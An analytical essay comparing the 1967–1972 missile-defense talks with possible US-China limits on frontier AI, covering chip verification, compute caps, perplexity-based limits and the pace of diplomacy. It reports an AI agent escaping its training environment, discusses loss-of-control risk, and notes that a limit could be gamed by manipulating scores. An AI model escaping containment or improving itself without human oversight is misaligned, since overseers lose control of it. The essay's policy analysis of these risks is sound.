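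A rival still affects what a government worried about losing control of AI will do, because that worry is a better reason for an agreement than for stopping alone. Suppose each country's program has a 10 percent chance of ending in a loss of control that harms both. If both continue and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 19 percent. If both stop, the chance falls to zero. If only one stops, it falls to 10 percent, and that country has also given up the race.

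Hendrycks and colleagues expect that, without an agreement, officials might accept even a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who was asked before the first atomic test what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable and answered three in a million.

### How do the conditions compare?

The table lists six conditions that made it easier for Moscow to accept limits between 1967 and 1972. Three of them are clearly less favorable for AI.

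| Condition | Missile defense, 1967–1972 | Frontier AI, late 2026 | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible technical failure | Soviet engineers could not tell warheads from decoys | AI agents have escaped test environments, but models keep getting more useful | Mixed |
| Trusted scientific channels | Pugwash and Paul Doty's study group | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Similar |
| A program to bargain away | Safeguard | American chip controls | Harder |
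| Rough parity | Equal numbers of ICBMs by the end of 1969 | An American lead that is difficult to measure | Harder |
| Countable objects | Launchers, interceptors and large radars | Chips and data centers, but not algorithms | Harder |
| Few decision-makers | Small groups of leaders, plus Congress | Two governments and several companies | Mixed |

The difference in technical failure probably matters most. AI has had visible failures. In September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped the closed environment where it was being trained, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes another alarm, which some people called "Black October", when AI systems found critical security flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure.

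The A-35 could do too little to work as a weapon, so Soviet leaders gave up less than governments would by limiting frontier AI, which works and caused alarm because these systems could do so much. An incident can also strengthen the case for building better models. People disclosed the flaws of Black October to repair them, so one official could conclude that such models are too dangerous to build, while another could conclude that the country needs to have the best one first.

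The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the nearest equivalent of Pugwash. Since October 2023 they have brought together Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell with Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Doty's group ended its 1967 Moscow meeting with only a list of questions, so the AI scientists agreed on more, and sooner. But there is little evidence that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders, and it is also unclear whether the AI dialogues have changed policy in Washington or Beijing.

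#### Something to trade

Nixon had a program that Moscow wanted to limit, the Safeguard missile defense system. The closest American equivalent today is the controls on advanced chips. When Nixon gave up most of Safeguard, the Soviets had fewer defenses to overcome. Lifting the chip controls would instead help Chinese developers build stronger models, which Washington would be trying to limit.

Supplying chips with conditions attached might work better. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that stop running unless their digital license is renewed regularly. Mueller observes that rewards work best when the benefits are ongoing but depend on good behavior, as they would with licensed chips. But Beijing would have good reason to refuse chips that Washington could switch off.

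#### Parity and the companies

Moscow accepted a freeze on missiles after it had caught up, and catching up was easier because the United States had stopped at 1,054 ICBMs. ChinaTalk's May 2024 essay *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* also argues that real negotiation began only when the Soviet Union was close to parity. By the 1970s each side could already destroy the other, and more weapons did little to change that. American AI laboratories have not stopped at any comparable point, so there may never be a moment when China has clearly caught up and a freeze looks fair to both sides.

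In one respect, more people would have to agree to limits on AI, because private companies own the data centers and employ the researchers. Kissinger and Dobrynin could settle the outline of a deal in private, but an American president who agreed to limit AI would have to impose the limit on those companies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts around five companies in the AI race, though the number could be as low as two or as high as a dozen. Some of them are now asking for limits themselves, which could make the president's task easier.

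### What could inspectors check?

Satellites could check compliance with most of the ABM Treaty because launchers and large radars were big, took years to build and had an obvious purpose. Data centers are also big, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared ones easily. They estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long. But a satellite cannot show whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or answering questions from millions of customers.

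Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could keep a register of where each one goes. They could also install tamper-evident cameras in data centers and send inspectors to count the chips. To check a chip's location, a computer at a known place could send it a signal and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. If the signal goes there and back within four thousandths of a second, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometers away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but could not make it seem closer. Signals from several places would narrow the location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, usually enough to tell which country the chip is in.

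Checking a training run is harder, because inspectors have to examine the work itself. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses look almost the same, so a government can hide one inside the other, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart could expose industrial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe recommend that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to make their military AI systems recognizably different from civilian ones. This might help control weapons, but it would do little about a civilian model that escaped from its developer.

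Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to inspect AI. A program would examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying. They call this speculative, and each government would still have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the program.

Human evaluators recently tried something similar at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluation group, study internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

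The METR assessment shows that an outsider can examine an AI company from the inside and report a conclusion. But readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, while the Cold War rivals could rely on their own satellites. If an American company keeps the evidence behind such an assessment from its American competitors, Washington is unlikely to show it to Chinese inspectors.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organizations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. They would monitor figures such as how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. An agreement to limit automated research would need this kind of information, which counting chips could not provide.

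### Why would a cap on computing power weaken?

The simplest limit to check would be a cap on the number of calculations, or operations, that a developer may use to train a model. Suppose two governments set the cap at C operations. If better algorithms make each operation g times as productive every year, then after t years a developer who obeys the cap can build a model that would originally have needed

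C × g^t

operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the yearly gain at about six. At that rate, a cap that stayed the same for five years would end up allowing the equivalent of 7,776 times as much computing power as its authors intended. To hold capability steady, the governments would have to divide the cap by six every year, and it would soon apply to data centers too small for satellites to pick out. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers had a similar weakness, since each launcher could carry more warheads.

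In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues called computing power the most robust indicator of what AI can do, citing a correlation of more than 95 percent with performance on standard tests. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a cap at that level would have allowed them.

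In any given year, a developer with more computing power can usually build a better model, even though the power needed to build a model of a given quality keeps falling. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on computing power could therefore slow development for a time, but the governments would have to keep lowering it, and each time they could argue again over whom it favored.

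### Could developers measure capability instead?

In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models based on a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers begin training a language model by having it predict the next piece of a text. If p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, the model's loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and its perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If it improved to one in five, its perplexity would fall to 5.

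Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who preferred perplexity to computing power as a measure for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right one. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

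On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The ABM Treaty had settled the first two in detail.

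Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but he had three objections to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to manipulate. Under a limit, developers would want a bad score instead of a good one, and they might find ways to get it without weakening the finished model. Finally, the limit would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

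Kaplan's last objection resembles Kosygin's prediction that a ban on missile defense would only shift spending to offensive weapons. Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements alongside loss, so negotiators could try to cover both stages of training, as SALT tried to cover both offensive and defensive weapons.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is a more basic difficulty, which is that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same improvement, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. This makes it hard to say how far ahead one country is, or how large the next permitted step should be. The problem is smaller once governments have chosen a limit, because inspectors then need to know only whether a model exceeds it. Even that requires a better score to mean a more capable model, and Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning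 shows why it may not.

Within two weeks, the two companies had exchanged figures that AI developers rarely publish. Rivals can evidently share sensitive information when they think the danger is great enough. But both companies are American, and their exchange binds neither government.

### Can diplomacy keep up?

The Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty 59 months after Glassboro. January 2022 is 59 months before December 2026, and ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Negotiators who had begun work on AI limits then would have started with systems that few people outside the field had heard of.

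AI progress has also become faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rose about 90 percent faster than before. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If that pace continued, progress that would have taken 59 months at the earlier rate would take less than 30. METR also calculated from Pachocki's published figures that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Lewis's warning applies to all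 these numbers, since "twice as fast" has no exact meaning on a scale without fixed units, but the different measures all show that progress has sped up.

According to ChinaTalk, a new military capability generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield during the Cold War, while new AI capabilities were already appearing every few months in 2024. Even at the slower pace, SALT failed to limit MIRVs before the Americans deployed them. An AI agreement that took five years to negotiate would need rules for changing its limits afterward. Altman and Brockman's idea of limits that change with the quality of safeguards would help, provided someone other than the developers decided when to change them.

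### The case for faster persuasion

Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, calls for the United States and China to move quickly to détente based on AI arms control. He describes strong public pressure in the United States. One poll found that 76 percent of people thought AI needed regulation, and almost 80 percent of Trump voters wanted more regulation. In 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data center projects worth $156 billion.

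The fight over data centers resembles the fight over Sentinel's bases near American cities, where public opinion turned within months. But Ferguson's evidence of a backlash comes from the United States. If Beijing expected the American public, on its own, to slow AI development, it would have less reason to make concessions, just as Moscow could have waited for Congress to stop Safeguard.

Governments can also move faster after a serious scare. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial nuclear test ban in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. But diplomats had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, so the crisis helped them finish work already under way. An AI accident would be more likely to produce an agreement if officials had already worked out how to measure and verify a limit.

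The 59 months between the Glassboro summit and the ABM Treaty overstate how long the Soviets needed to accept limits on missile defense. Negotiations took only 30 of those months, and events that had little to do with missile defense took up much of the rest.

### The case for slower persuasion

In 2024, ChinaTalk called it "absurd" to think that either side would voluntarily restrain its own AI development before reaching an obvious plateau. That seems too strong for developers after the two companies' proposals of late 2026, but it still describes the American government fairly well. Ferguson points out that Washington decided not to regulate AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new regulator and said its strategy was to achieve "global AI dominance".

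Experts also disagree about whether slowing down would make the world safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race to human-level AI might be more stable. Miles Brundage, by contrast, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument is weaker if the danger is losing control of AI, because knowing what a rival has built does not make that system easier to control. But a government that wanted to keep racing could still cite her, just as American supporters of missile defense could cite the physicists who thought it feasible.

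Critics of the nuclear comparison give another reason an AI agreement could take longer, one that persuasion cannot remove. Mueller attributes mutual nuclear vulnerability mostly to the physical difficulty of missile defense and much less to any American wish to be vulnerable. The 1972 ABM Treaty confirmed a vulnerability that neither side could easily escape. No comparable obstacle yet prevents a country from pulling ahead in AI, so an AI agreement would have to create limits that, for missile defense, largely existed already.

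Washington and Beijing could well fear losing control of AI in less than five years, since each can gather the evidence from its own models. A verified limit on those models' capabilities will probably take longer, unless an accident frightens both governments at once. They are more likely to agree on a narrower rule against AI improving itself without human oversight. Kaplan and the scientists who met in Beijing both want to prevent that, and the rule would not require either country to stay permanently behind the other. To enforce it, however, each government would need to know how the other's laboratories do their research, which the laboratories have so far treated as their most valuable secret.
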